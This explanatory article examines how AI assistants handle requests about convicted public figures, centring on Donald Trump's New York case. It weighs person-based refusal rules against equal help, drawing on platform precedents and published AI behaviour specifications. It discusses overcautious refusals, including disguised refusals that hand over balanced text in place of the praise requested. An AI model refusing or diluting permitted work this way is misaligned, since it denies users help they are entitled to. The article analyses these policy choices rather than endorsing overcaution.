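# How AI assistants should treat public figures who have criminal convictions or legal findings against them

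## What courts decide and what people ask assistants to write

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write biographies, speeches, poems and jokes on request. Many requests concern public figures, meaning politicians, executives, entertainers and others whose role or fame gives people a stronger claim to discuss what they do. Some have criminal convictions, and others have lost civil cases or been the subject of a formal finding by a regulator. The companies that build assistants therefore have to decide whether a court's decision should change only the facts the assistant states or also whether it writes the piece at all.

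How an assistant should treat these public figures depends partly on what the court decided, but people use "found guilty" for a jury's verdict, a lost lawsuit and a regulator's fine alike. In this reference, a conviction is a criminal court's ruling, after a trial or a guilty plea, that a person committed an offence. "Legal finding" covers convictions, findings in civil cases and formal findings by regulators.

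### From accusation to final judgment

Anyone can make an accusation, and an accusation proves nothing. It becomes a charge when a prosecutor or grand jury formally alleges an offence. (A grand jury, used in parts of the United States, is a panel of citizens that hears the prosecution's evidence in private.) A charge is not a legal finding. It means only that the prosecutor or grand jury thinks the evidence is strong enough to proceed. The defendant then pleads guilty or stands trial, where the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A guilty plea or verdict leads to a conviction, and the judge passes sentence. If there is an appeal, a higher court mostly looks for legal mistakes and does not hear the witnesses again. The judgment becomes final when the appeals have run out or the deadline for them has passed.

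Donald Trump's New York case has gone through nearly all of these steps. A grand jury indicted him on 30 March 2023, and the trial jury convicted him on 34 counts on 30 May 2024 (Michigan Public, 2024). Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, said the jurors had reached "a unanimous conclusion beyond a reasonable doubt", using the criminal standard of proof (WHDH, *Manhattan DA Alvin Bragg holds news conference on Trump trial*).

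In what is usually called "the hush money conviction", the jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records, not of paying hush money. Late in the 2016 campaign, his lawyer, Michael Cohen, paid the adult film performer Stormy Daniels $130,000 to keep quiet about a sexual encounter that Trump denies. The falsified records were those of the repayments to Cohen. RallyPoint's *Former President Trump found guilty in historic New York criminal case* matches the 34 counts to 11 invoices, 12 ledger entries and 11 cheques, nine of which Trump signed.

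New York law divides falsifying business records into two degrees. Making a false entry in a business's records with intent to defraud is the second-degree offence, a misdemeanour (Public.Law, *N.Y. Penal Law Section 175.05*). It becomes a first-degree offence, a class E felony, when the intent to defraud includes an intent to commit, aid or conceal another crime (New York State Senate, *Falsifying business records in the first degree*). In Trump's case, the other crime was a state election offence, conspiring to promote a candidate by unlawful means. Jurors could find those unlawful means in breaches of federal campaign finance law, false tax returns or other false business records. An assistant that writes "convicted of election fraud" or "convicted of paying off a porn star" misstates the offence.

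Judge Juan Merchan sentenced Trump on 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump returned to office. Merchan could have imposed up to four years in prison but chose an unconditional discharge, which carries no prison, fine or supervision. According to PBS NewsHour's *Judge sentences Trump in hush money case* (2025), he called the legal protection of the presidency a factor "that overrides all others", but added that such protections "do not erase a jury verdict". Trump could bring an ordinary appeal only after he was sentenced.

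That appeal now runs on two tracks. In the state courts, the Appellate Division, New York's mid-level appeal court, heard argument on 5 November 2026. Trump's lawyers challenged the jury instructions, according to CBS News' *Trump's lawyers argue for his criminal conviction in "hush money" case*. Law360's *Trump's Hush Money Conviction Examined By Wary NY Panel* reports that they also argued that the district attorney had intruded on federal authority by relying on election violations and had violated presidential immunity. Prosecutors had already told the court that the Supreme Court's 2024 immunity ruling left the conviction "unaffected", according to Law360's *DA Says Trump's NY Hush Money Conviction Must Stand*.

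Trump also wants to move the case to federal court and have it dismissed there on immunity grounds. A federal district judge, Alvin Hellerstein, refused the move three times, most recently in August 2026, and died in October. On 23 November a federal appeals court held that Hellerstein had been wrong to treat such a move as impossible after a conviction and to find no good cause for Trump's late request. In a two-page order quoted in ABC News' *Trump granted new chance to potentially erase his hush money case* (2026), the court asked that "no further proceedings occur in the state courts" for now. According to Newsday's *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path* (2026), a new district judge must rule promptly on the move, and the state court may be unable to decide its own appeal in the meantime.

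As of early December 2026, the conviction stands but is under appeal. Any accurate statement of a finding includes its status (under appeal, final, overturned, pardoned or spent), and the status is the part that goes out of date. An assistant relying on training data from September 2026 would report Hellerstein's August refusal as the latest development.

### Civil findings, regulators and settlements

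In a civil case, one party sues another, and the court decides whether the defendant is liable, usually for money, rather than guilty. The usual American standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which English courts call the balance of probabilities. Both mean more likely than not, or anything over 50 per cent. Some American civil claims require a higher standard, "clear and convincing" evidence. Courts generally decline to put a number on reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, but it is far enough from the ordinary civil standard that the same events can produce opposite results. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, and in 1997 a civil jury held him liable for the same deaths. Both verdicts were proper because the juries were asked different questions. An acquittal therefore means that the prosecution failed to meet the criminal standard, not that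 the court found the defendant innocent. Trump also has civil findings against him, including the 2023 verdict that he sexually abused and defamed the writer E. Jean Carroll, and it is incorrect to call any of them convictions.

Regulators such as securities, medical and election authorities can also find that someone broke their rules and impose a fine or a ban. They commonly apply the civil standard of proof, and the person often has a right to challenge the decision in court. A regulator may also refer the matter to prosecutors, but there is no conviction unless they charge the person and win.

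Settlements are harder to describe correctly, because the case ends by agreement before anyone rules on the disputed facts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, has long let defendants settle while neither admitting nor denying its allegations. Since 1972 it had also made them promise not to deny the allegations in public. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds 'No Deny' Settlement Policy* (2026) explains that the SEC dropped this requirement in May 2026 and will not enforce the old promises, though it can still demand an admission as part of a settlement. Bloomberg Government's *SEC 'Gag Rule' Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) describes the change as retroactive in effect, so an executive who settled years ago may now say publicly that the allegations were false. A biography that says this executive "admitted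 fraud" is wrong unless the settlement contained an admission, while "paid to settle the SEC's allegations of fraud, without admitting them" is clumsier but accurate.

### Overturned, pardoned, spent

When an appeal court overturns a guilty verdict, the person is no longer convicted in law, but a biographer may still report both the jury's conviction and its reversal. The reason for the reversal matters. A court may find that no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence, which comes close to clearing the defendant, or it may find a procedural fault and leave prosecutors free to try again. If Trump's immunity argument succeeds, his conviction could be overturned without any court deciding that the business records were true, so saying he had been "exonerated" would overstate the ruling.

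The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether a Presidential Pardon Expunges Judicial and Executive Branch Records* (2006) that a presidential pardon lifts the punishment and the legal disabilities but "does not erase the conviction as a historical fact". The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* also tells applicants that a pardon does not signify innocence and that the record afterwards shows both the conviction and the pardon. States mostly agree. Nevada's Board of Pardons writes that "a pardon forgives but does not forget" in its *Effect of a Pardon*.

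An assistant has to look at the particular pardon before drawing any inference about guilt, because American case law offers no safe general rule. In *Ex parte Garland* (1866), the Supreme Court wrote that a full pardon "blots out of existence the guilt", but the Office of Legal Counsel points out that later courts have not taken this literally. In *Burdick v. United States* (1915), the Court took nearly the opposite view and called acceptance of a pardon a confession of guilt. Yet President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 pardon of Carl Buck declared that Buck was innocent and had been the victim of an unjust conviction.

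An assistant also has to check that there was a conviction. Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon before anyone had charged Nixon with a crime. A commutation, which people often confuse with a pardon, shortens the sentence but leaves the conviction in place. A president can pardon only federal offences and some local ones in Washington, D.C., so Trump cannot pardon himself for a New York felony, though New York's governor could pardon him.

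Spent convictions come from a different idea, that a person should eventually be able to leave an offence behind. Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, a conviction becomes spent after a period that depends on the sentence. For many purposes, such as most job applications, the person may then answer questions about their record as if the conviction had never happened. Sensitive occupations are an exception, and convictions that led to some grave sentences never become spent. The United States has no single equivalent. Its states seal or expunge records under rules that vary so much that the Supreme Court has called them a "national patchwork". New York's sealing statute, published by the New York State Senate, excludes sex offences and most class A felonies, the most serious class, and sets other conditions.

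None of these laws changes what happened in court, and sealing an official record does not remove newspaper reports from archives. Assistants learn from such reports, so they may readily recount a conviction that an employer's background check would no longer show.

### Five requests and three decisions

Suppose five users each ask an assistant for something about the same convicted politician, such as Donald Trump. The first wants a short biography, the second a campaign speech for the politician to deliver, the third a poem of praise, and the fourth a satirical sketch. The fifth asks, "Is this person a criminal?"

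For each request, the assistant must make three decisions, and arguments about this subject often go wrong by treating them as one. The first is what it may state as fact, which depends on the kind and status of the finding. The second is whether to mention the finding when the user has not asked about it. The third is whether to do the task or refuse. A refusal can be open ("I won't write this") or disguised, as when the user asks for a poem of praise and receives a balanced profile in verse.

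| Request | What may it state as fact? | Mention the finding unasked? | Do the task at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography | The offence, the counts, the sentence and the current status | Probably, though in three sentences it competes with a whole career | Few people object |
| Campaign speech | The candidate may call the verdict unjust; "the court cleared me" would be false | A speechwriter would often leave it out | Disputed, since the text helps a convicted person win power |
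| Poem of praise | Little, though "he never broke a law" is a factual claim even in rhyme | The genre works against it | Disputed, since the text honours the person |
| Satirical sketch | Invented scenes, provided that readers can tell they are invented | It is the obvious material | Disputed, since the text mocks a real person |
| "Is this person a criminal?" | The conviction and its status | The user has asked | A refusal would withhold a public record |

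These decisions are separate. An assistant could agree to write the campaign speech and leave out the conviction because the candidate would, but still decline to write a false claim that the candidate was acquitted. It could also mention the conviction in every biography but name the wrong offence.

The last request looks the easiest, but "criminal" has two meanings. It can mean someone whom a court has convicted of a crime, and in that sense the answer about Trump is yes, for as long as the conviction stands. It can also mean a person of criminal character, which no jury has judged. An assistant can reply that a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felonies in May 2024, that he denies wrongdoing and that the case is under appeal, and leave the user to judge his character.

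Developers can use content-based or person-based rules to decide whether an assistant should do a task. A content-based rule depends only on what the text would say, such as a rule against presenting invented crimes as real. A person-based rule changes what the assistant will write because of who the text is about or for, such as a rule against praising people convicted of fraud.

There are three competing positions on how assistants should make these decisions. The first is that a conviction is a reason to refuse some requests, such as praise or campaign material, that the assistant would fulfil for someone else. The second is that the assistant should give everyone the same help whatever their record, and state the finding accurately wherever it is relevant. The third is that the assistant should leave out some findings, particularly old, minor or spent ones, unless the user asks about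 them or the subject makes them relevant.

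## The case for refusing some requests because of a conviction

Some people who write for a living already turn down clients because of a conviction. The financier Jeffrey Epstein pleaded guilty in 2008 to sex crimes involving a minor. *Inside Jeffrey Epstein's push to cleanse his past online* (Hsu and Bensinger, 2026), which draws on thousands of pages of emails and financial records, reports that many reputation firms refused to work with him after he served his jail term, though he always found someone else to pay. Under a person-based rule, AI assistants would refuse as those firms did.

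### Praise, victims and prediction

The first argument for such a rule is that praise on demand can help restore a wrongdoer's standing at the victims' expense. Epstein's helpers placed flattering articles, which did not mention that he was a sex offender, on the contributor pages of HuffPost and Forbes. They also edited his Wikipedia entry and built websites about his philanthropy, using writers in the Philippines who reworked the copy hundreds of times. Between 2012 and 2017 the MIT Media Lab accepted $750,000 from him. Investigators hired by the university later said the Wikipedia edits may have influenced that decision. Praise like this suggests to readers that the achievements outweigh the offence. It also makes the person more believable, including when he denies what a victim says.

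One consultant on Epstein's campaign billed him nearly $51,000 in seven months, and Epstein complained constantly about the results. An assistant can write similar copy in minutes for almost nothing, so cost no longer deters anyone. A refusal might therefore matter more from an assistant than from a publicist.

Much of what Jeffrey Epstein's team did would have been deceptive for any client. They ran fake Wikipedia accounts, invented a sports-loving Jeffrey Epstein, and pushed up search results for a hair transplant doctor of the same name. A content-based rule against fake accounts and personas would cover the first two, and no rule about Epstein himself would have applied to an article about the doctor. A person-based rule is needed for an article that praises Epstein's support for science without saying anything false. An assistant could insist on mentioning his conviction, but the client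 could delete that line before publishing, so refusing to write the article is more reliable.

Supporters also argue that past conduct predicts how someone will use a text. If a man convicted of investment fraud asks for a letter to investors, an assistant has more reason for caution than it would with a stranger. This argument applies only when the text is for the convicted person and resembles what they used to commit the offence, so it doesn't cover a student who asks for a poem about the fraudster. An assistant also rarely knows who is typing, so the fraudster can avoid this caution by leaving out his name.

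### Why the trigger should be a verdict

A developer that refuses a request because of a conviction can point to a public judgment instead of having to defend its own opinion of the person. If the conviction followed a trial, that judgment also rests on safeguards no developer can match, because a developer cannot compel people to testify or hand over documents, or have a defence lawyer cross-examine the witnesses.

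A verdict is also an easier standard to apply. *R. Kelly and XXXTentacion camps react to Spotify removing their music* (2018), a Los Angeles Times report on Spotify's removal of the two musicians from its playlists, suggested that a conviction for sexual assault "could be an easy call". The harder cases were people like the lead performer of the band PWR BTTM, whom several fans had accused of predatory behaviour but no prosecutor had charged.

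A guilty verdict establishes that the person committed the offence. Because the court doesn't also decide whether anyone should write a poem for that person, the developer still has to choose which offences count, which requests to refuse and for how long.

### What happened when platforms tried it

Online platforms began judging people for their conduct elsewhere well before AI assistants became common, though few have used a conviction as the trigger.

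Spotify announced on 10 May 2018 that it might change how it worked with artists who did something "especially harmful or hateful", such as violence against children or sexual violence. It removed the singer R. Kelly from its own playlists and automatic recommendations but left his songs on the service for anyone who searched. Nine months earlier, according to The Independent, the company had said it did not alter its library in response to an artist's actions.

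Women had been accusing Kelly of sexual misconduct for two decades. He denied the accusations, and his management pointed out that he had no conviction and faced no charges. The rapper XXXTentacion, whom Spotify also removed from its playlists, was awaiting trial on charges of beating and strangling his pregnant ex-girlfriend. His representatives sent out a list of more than a dozen artists, including David Bowie and Michael Jackson, who had faced accusations and were still on the service. Spotify gave no standard of evidence. It told reporters that it tried to decide "on a case-by-case basis" and would not discuss individual artists, according to WRAL's *Spotify Pulls R. Kelly and XXXTentacion From Playlists, Stirring a Debate*. A writer for The Conversation called the removals a dangerous trend towards censorship.

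The policy lasted about three weeks. According to Rolling Stone's *Spotify’s ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy Is Officially Dead*, Spotify restored XXXTentacion on 24 May after Kendrick Lamar and others objected, and on 30 May its chief executive, Daniel Ek, admitted that the company "could have done a much better job". Days later Spotify dropped the rule on artists' conduct, conceding that its language was vague and had made artists fear that an allegation, or a mistake in their youth, would count against them. "We don't aim to play judge and jury", it wrote. It kept the other half of the policy, which bans content whose main purpose is to incite hatred or violence.

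WU Vienna's *Do scandals hurt music sales* (2026) describes a study of several music scandals, which found that R. Kelly's streams fell sharply once Spotify stopped promoting him. Tracks that stayed on playlists saw no comparable drop, and boycott calls alone produced no lasting fall in streams. Morris (2018), in *Spotify, Pandora, and Apple All Booted R. Kelly From Their Playlists*, had reported on 22 May that Kelly's Spotify streams were slightly up, but the later study used far more data. Spotify never put him back on its playlists, even after withdrawing the policy. Withholding promotion can therefore hurt someone whose work remains available, which supports the case for refusing to write praise but also makes a mistaken refusal more harmful.

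A conviction is a clearer trigger, but it comes later and applies to different people. A conviction rule would have left Kelly on the playlists until September 2021, when a federal jury found him guilty of racketeering and sex trafficking. It would also have applied to Chuck Berry, whom a jury convicted in 1961 of taking a 14-year-old girl across state lines for immoral purposes.

The day after Kelly's verdict, Spotify and its main rivals still offered his full catalogue, MyJoyOnline reported. A week later, YouTube closed two of his official channels and barred him from owning others, on the ground that he had abused his power in the music industry to commit his crimes. It left his music elsewhere on the site, according to CBS News' *YouTube removes R. Kelly's official channels, but keeps music*. Under the rule that Rap-Up (2021) describes, YouTube could close the channel of someone who had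 pleaded guilty to or been convicted of a very serious crime, if the channel's content was closely related to the crime. This is the nearest platform precedent for a conviction rule, but it is narrow. YouTube's current guidance for creators lists harmful conduct on or off the platform, including violence and fraud, and does not mention convictions.

Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, took more care over evidence than Spotify had. GamesIndustry.biz reported that dozens of streamers were accused of abuse or sexual assault in 2020. Twitch responded with *Our Plan for Addressing Severe Off-Service Misconduct* (2021), which covers conduct that happens entirely elsewhere but poses a substantial safety risk to Twitch users. This includes deadly violence, terrorism, membership of a known hate group, sexual assault and the sexual exploitation of children. Tubefilter (2023) reported that Twitch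 had added doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and swatting (sending armed police to someone's home with a false emergency call).

Twitch punishes streamers for misconduct outside its service without waiting for a court ruling. It requires a preponderance of evidence, the usual standard in American civil cases, and hired a law firm that specialises in investigating sexual assault and discrimination to help gather it. It acts only after the investigation ends. The penalty is suspension or a permanent ban, according to Fortune (2021). Twitch tells the parties the outcome but does not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats streamers alike. It also concedes that these cases are "vastly more complex" than misconduct on its own service and that it depends on the police and other companies for evidence. An AI developer could hardly run such an inquiry for every public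 figure whom users mention, and would not need to if it relied on convictions.

The rule at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is closer to what an assistant would need, because it covers what other people write about a person as well as the person's own account. *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* applies to people and groups that Meta has listed for their ties to violence, including those the US government has named as terrorists or drug kingpins. It defines a serial murderer as anyone who has committed two or more murders on separate occasions, and none of its definitions here depends on a conviction.

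For years Meta banned all "praise, support or representation" of anyone on a secret list of thousands of names, including musical acts. The Intercept (2023) reported that Meta was loosening the ban and had admitted internally that it had censored more speech than it intended. Meta now removes "glorification", defined mainly as justifying or celebrating the violence or hate, and allows news reporting, neutral discussion, condemnation and some satire. It removes the statement "Hitler did nothing wrong", but lets a user write that Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, shows how complex radicalisation can be. For its most dangerous category, however, Meta may also remove positive remarks that do not glorify the violence, and it removes posts whose intent is unclear. The advertising version of Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* still bars praise of any designated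 person.

### Narrow rules and a general bar

A developer that wants a conviction rule can limit it in at least three ways. The assistant can refuse only praise of the crime, only praise and promotion of people convicted of grave offences, or only requests related to the offence, as YouTube did with channels. Under a general bar, the assistant would refuse anything beyond a plain statement of fact about anyone with a conviction. The table applies each version to the five requests about Donald Trump.

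| Request | Only praise of the crime | Only grave offences | Only related offences | General bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography | Write | Write | Write | Write a bare record |
| Campaign speech | Write, unless it celebrates the offence | Write | Arguably refuse | Refuse |
| Poem of praise | Write, unless it celebrates the offence | Write | Write | Refuse |
| Satirical sketch | Write | Write | Write | Refuse |
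| "Is this person a criminal?" | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |

The general bar gives the strangest results, because it would protect a convicted politician from satire but not an unconvicted rival, and would treat a minor offence like a murder. Philosophers who study praise for wrongdoers do not ask for such a sweeping rule. Archer and Matheson, in *Honouring and Admiring the Immoral*, reject a single rule and weigh the reasons for and against honouring someone in each case.

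Refusing only requests to praise the crime is easy to defend, but such a rule hardly depends on who the person is. An assistant that won't celebrate sex trafficking can refuse no matter who did it, and the conviction matters only as proof that the crime took place.

A rule limited to related offences would again depend on the developer's opinion. Trump's offence was falsifying business records, but its link to an election offence made it a felony. A critic would say the offence is closely related to a campaign speech, while a supporter would say it was a bookkeeping matter. The developer would have to choose between these views during an election, and the choice would put one candidate at a disadvantage.

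The remaining version applies only to grave offences. The table shows no refusals under it because first-degree falsification is in New York's lowest class of felony. For R. Kelly, the assistant would refuse to write a poem of praise but would write the biography and the satire. This version keeps most of the advantages of relying on a verdict, as long as the developer publishes its list of offences in advance. However, it would be hard to decide whether to list some offences, such as hate speech, because the law differs so much between countries.

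### Objections and replies

One objection is that refusal adds a punishment to the sentence. Judge Merchan gave Trump an unconditional discharge, and an assistant that refused to write his speeches would impose a penalty of its own, with no end date and no appeal. Defenders reply that a private company owes nobody praise. Ange-Marie Alfaro, a professor at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that declining to offer Kelly free promotion was "the right middle ground", since his songs were still available. This reply works well for a poem of praise but less well for a campaign speech, because the candidate's opponent still gets the help. A developer could soften the objection by setting a time limit on the refusal and lifting it as soon as a court overturns the conviction.

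Refusals may also hurt biographers and satirists. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, found the company's approach to the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", overbroad, partly because Meta might wrongly remove posts that only report on violence. Unlike a moderator, an assistant can ask what the text is for. But a satirist's request for a mock-heroic ode to R. Kelly is almost the same as a fan's, and the fan can claim to be a satirist, so a rule that allows satire will also allow some sincere praise.

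The strongest objection to the platform precedents is that hosting a person is different from writing about one. A Twitch ban mainly penalizes the streamer, but an assistant that refuses to write a poem about a convicted singer penalizes the user, who may be a student or a novelist and has done nothing wrong. The Twitch and YouTube rules are therefore precedents for turning away a convicted customer, and only Meta's rule covers what other people write.

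Supporters of refusal can answer that an assistant is more involved than a host, because it composes the words. A printer may take a job that a ghostwriter would decline, and Spotify likewise distinguished hosting Kelly's songs from recommending them. This argument is weaker when someone will take public responsibility for the text, as a politician does by delivering a speech. Nobody takes that responsibility for an anonymous article praising Epstein's philanthropy, so the developer has a much better reason to refuse that request.

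## The case for helping equally and stating convictions accurately

Supporters of a content-based rule point out that when an assistant refuses to write a poem about R. Kelly, it denies help to the user who asked. In their view, a conviction is a fact about the subject that limits what the assistant may say about him and sometimes has to be mentioned, but it is no reason to help the user less. The assistant would still refuse some requests about convicted people, such as requests to claim falsely that a court acquitted them or to call for attacks on their accusers, but it would refuse the same kinds of requests about anyone else.

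### Users, rivals and scale

People often have ordinary reasons to want flattering text about someone with a record. In the United States, defence lawyers commonly submit letters before sentencing in which relatives and colleagues praise the defendant's character. Applicants for a pardon collect similar letters. A debate coach may want the strongest speech for a convicted candidate so that opponents can practise answering it. Families also have to write eulogies for relatives who had convictions.

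An assistant with a rule against praising convicted people would refuse all of them along with the dishonest publicist. Asking what the text is for would not reliably tell them apart. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intentions. When the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the model should usually assume the best and help.

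In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that works best across all of them. Most people who ask for an ode to R. Kelly are probably fans, parodists or students, and one more ode does little damage. Someone who asks for 200 admiring articles under different bylines probably wants to pass them off as the work of many writers, so an assistant can refuse that request whoever the articles are about.

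The argument for equal treatment is clearest in an election. If an AI assistant refused to help anyone with a conviction, it would write a speech for one candidate but not for a convicted opponent. American law lets a person with a felony conviction run for president, so the assistant's developer would be adding a handicap that the law doesn't impose.

Whether two cases are alike depends on the task. Defenders of refusal can reply that fairness only requires treating like cases alike and that the candidates are not alike, but false entries in a company's ledger have no bearing on a speech about farm subsidies. The entries are relevant to a speech about the candidate's honesty in business, where a content-based rule already stops the assistant from writing that no court ever found against him.

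A developer's mistakes matter more when its models have many users. If a ghostwriter declines a job, the client can hire another, but a single rule for OpenAI's models changes what help hundreds of millions of people can get. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the company's models judged requests by its own view of the social good, the company would be deciding what is moral for everyone.

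Scale also strengthens the case against helping equally, because it lets AI assistants produce a lot of praise for wrongdoers with little effort. Limiting volume for every subject would solve part of that problem, but it wouldn't prevent a single flattering article that leaves out the conviction.

### What OpenAI tells its models

The Model Spec is a behaviour specification, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Each rule in it has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but users and developers can explicitly switch off a user-level default. In the October 2025 version, none of the root rules on fairness, privacy, hateful content and extremism makes a conviction a reason to refuse, and neither do the user-level rules on objectivity and persuasion.

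OpenAI's fairness rule comes close to requiring equal help but doesn't fully require it. The rule asks the model to consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards in similar situations. In OpenAI's example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. However, the rule bans discrimination based on demographic details and protected traits, and a criminal record isn't obviously either. A developer could refuse to write odes to convicted people without breaking this rule if it could show that the record is relevant to an ode. That would be hard to show, although it would be easy to show that a fraud conviction is relevant to a letter in which the convicted person asks strangers to invest.

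OpenAI's rule against having an agenda supports both helping equally and stating convictions accurately. OpenAI lists refusing to discuss controversial topics as a way of steering users, which counts against refusing requests about convicted people. It also lists concealing relevant facts, which counts against writing a biography that omits the verdict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had already set out the thinking behind this in February 2025, when it endorsed "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions.

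An example about Joseph Stalin best shows how far OpenAI takes this. A user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation, even if it cites the millions of deaths his regime caused. The approved reply mentions those deaths and then makes the argument, beginning with industrialisation. By this standard, a model would have little basis for refusing to argue for a politician convicted of falsifying business records.

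The sentence about the deaths would be awkward in a poem, where adding balance the user didn't ask for can amount to a disguised refusal. OpenAI treats creative work separately and tells the model to comply without imposing an objective point of view. So an ode to a convicted politician need not open with a line about the conviction, though an essay praising the politician might.

OpenAI's limits on praise and mockery depend on content. The model must not praise or assist extremist agendas that promote violence, and OpenAI rules out a recruiting pamphlet for Islamic State even with a disclaimer. That rule would block a tribute to Anders Breivik's cause, but not a poem about R. Kelly's voice. The rule on hateful content protects groups defined by traits such as race, religion and disability, and does not list people with convictions. A model may also make fun of an individual when the user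 asks for it. OpenAI's example is a short, balding professor who wants a roast. A satirical sketch about a convicted politician is therefore acceptable unless its jokes attack the politician's religion or race.

On privacy, the model should share information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm if disclosed. A mayor's office phone number meets both conditions, unlike her personal mobile number. A president's felony conviction clearly meets them too. An actor's thirty-year-old shoplifting conviction may be just as public, but it is less clear whether the model should share it, because disclosing it could cause harm.

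OpenAI allows its models to write a persuasive speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice, for any politician or party. It forbids messages designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit political campaigning, including mass-produced political messages, so a campaign that writes all its material with ChatGPT may break the company's terms. This restriction applies whether or not the candidate has a conviction.

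### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. There is no specific rule about convictions, so most requests about convicted people call for this judgement.

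OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users may still explicitly request a one-sided answer, but the model must not assume they want one because it would please them. This matters more now because the new version also covers the use of past chats and memories, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). A model may remember that a user admires Trump. If that user asks for a short biography, the biography should still include the conviction, just as it would for a user who despises him. If the user asks for a tribute, the model can write one.

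Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the red lines were unchanged, the order of authority was fundamentally the same, and the document was similar in philosophy and practice. The rules on fairness, hateful content and extremism are therefore probably much the same in substance, even if OpenAI has reworded them. Mowshowitz did notice that root rules now put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and breaches of applicable law. That could make a model more cautious about discussing an old criminal record in a country whose law restricts the use of such records.

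All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company admits that they do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a user may still get a refusal that OpenAI would consider a mistake.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues describe the 84-page constitution that Anthropic published on 21 January 2026 as mostly broad standards, plus seven things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties or generating child sexual abuse material. None of the seven concerns people with convictions, and the passages on even-handedness and honesty set no separate rule for them.

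The passage on even-handedness compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across deep political divides. Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and make the best case for a position when asked. It also wants Claude to avoid false balance and state well-established facts plainly, even if some users dislike them. A jury's verdict is such a fact, but whether the prosecution should have brought the case is a contested question.

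The constitution's honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. Writing a persuasive essay or playing a role the user has set up doesn't count as lying, so Claude can write "no one has served this country better" in a campaign speech. In its own voice, it must not create a false impression through selective framing. If it declines part of a task, it should say so rather than hand over a deliberately weak poem. A false accusation of crime would fall under Anthropic's general instructions to weigh harm to third parties and legal harm to the company.

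Broad standards make equal treatment harder. Mor and colleagues point out that rules tend to impose the same requirements in every case, while standards leave more room for bias in the person or system applying them. Claude might judge an ode to one convicted politician harmless and an ode to another distasteful, even though no one wrote a rule treating them differently. One way to check for this is to send Claude pairs of prompts that are identical except for the name. Mor and colleagues also complain that the constitution offers little detail about Anthropic's more specific guidelines, so Anthropic could have an internal rule about convicted people that users don't know about.

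Neither company has published answers to the five requests about a convicted politician, but their general rules imply these.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Short biography | Write it objectively and include the conviction | Write it and include the conviction as relevant information |
| Campaign speech | Write it for a broad audience, without targeting a group | Write it as persuasion, without deceiving the audience about the verdict |
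| Poem of praise | Write it without forcing balance into it | Write it, or decline openly |
| Satirical sketch | Write it, without insults based on protected traits | Write it, after weighing any harm to the subject |
| "Is this person a criminal?" | State the conviction and its status | State the conviction and its status plainly |

### How Wikipedia and newsrooms handle a record

Editors of reference works had to decide what to say about criminal allegations and convictions long before AI assistants did. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living people requires editors to presume that an accused person is innocent until convicted by a court. If the person is not a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion of a crime unless there has been a conviction. But a noteworthy, relevant and well-documented allegation about a public figure belongs in the article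 even if the subject objects to it.

The policy also requires editors to explain court outcomes that appear to conflict, such as the two verdicts on O. J. Simpson. It forbids them to use trial transcripts and other court records to support claims about a living person, which guards against amateurs misreading a docket or finding someone else with the same name. An assistant with a search tool can make both mistakes, so it should look for a reliable report of the judgment and use the court's own documents to check the wording of the offence.

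A separate dispute is whether the opening sentence should call someone a "convicted felon." Wikipedia's style manual tells editors to build the opening around what made the person notable and not to overload it with other roles. In 2025 the article on Jeffrey Epstein began by calling him a financier and child sex offender. The article on Trump began by calling him a politician, media personality and businessman, and mentioned his felony conviction later in the introduction. Editors can defend both choices under the manual's guidance, because most people know of Epstein through his crimes, while Trump would be famous without his conviction.

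The label "convicted felon" is also imprecise. It covers both a murderer and a man who signed false cheques, and readers will often imagine something worse than false cheques. An assistant does better to say what the court decided, as in "a New York jury convicted him in 2024 of falsifying business records, and he is appealing".

News organisations take similar care with wording. The Associated Press stylebook warns reporters against writing that police arrested someone "for" a killing, because the phrase implies guilt before trial. The BBC's editorial guidelines require "due accuracy", meaning accuracy that suits the kind of output, the audience's likely expectations and any signposting that shapes them. A comedy sketch and a news bulletin can both meet that standard with very different amounts of detail.

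Newsrooms are an imperfect model for an assistant because editors choose their subjects and publish under their own names, while an assistant writes what a user asks for and rarely learns where the text is used. Newsroom rules work well for wording a finding but are less useful for a poem that someone else will publish.

### When leaving out a conviction misleads

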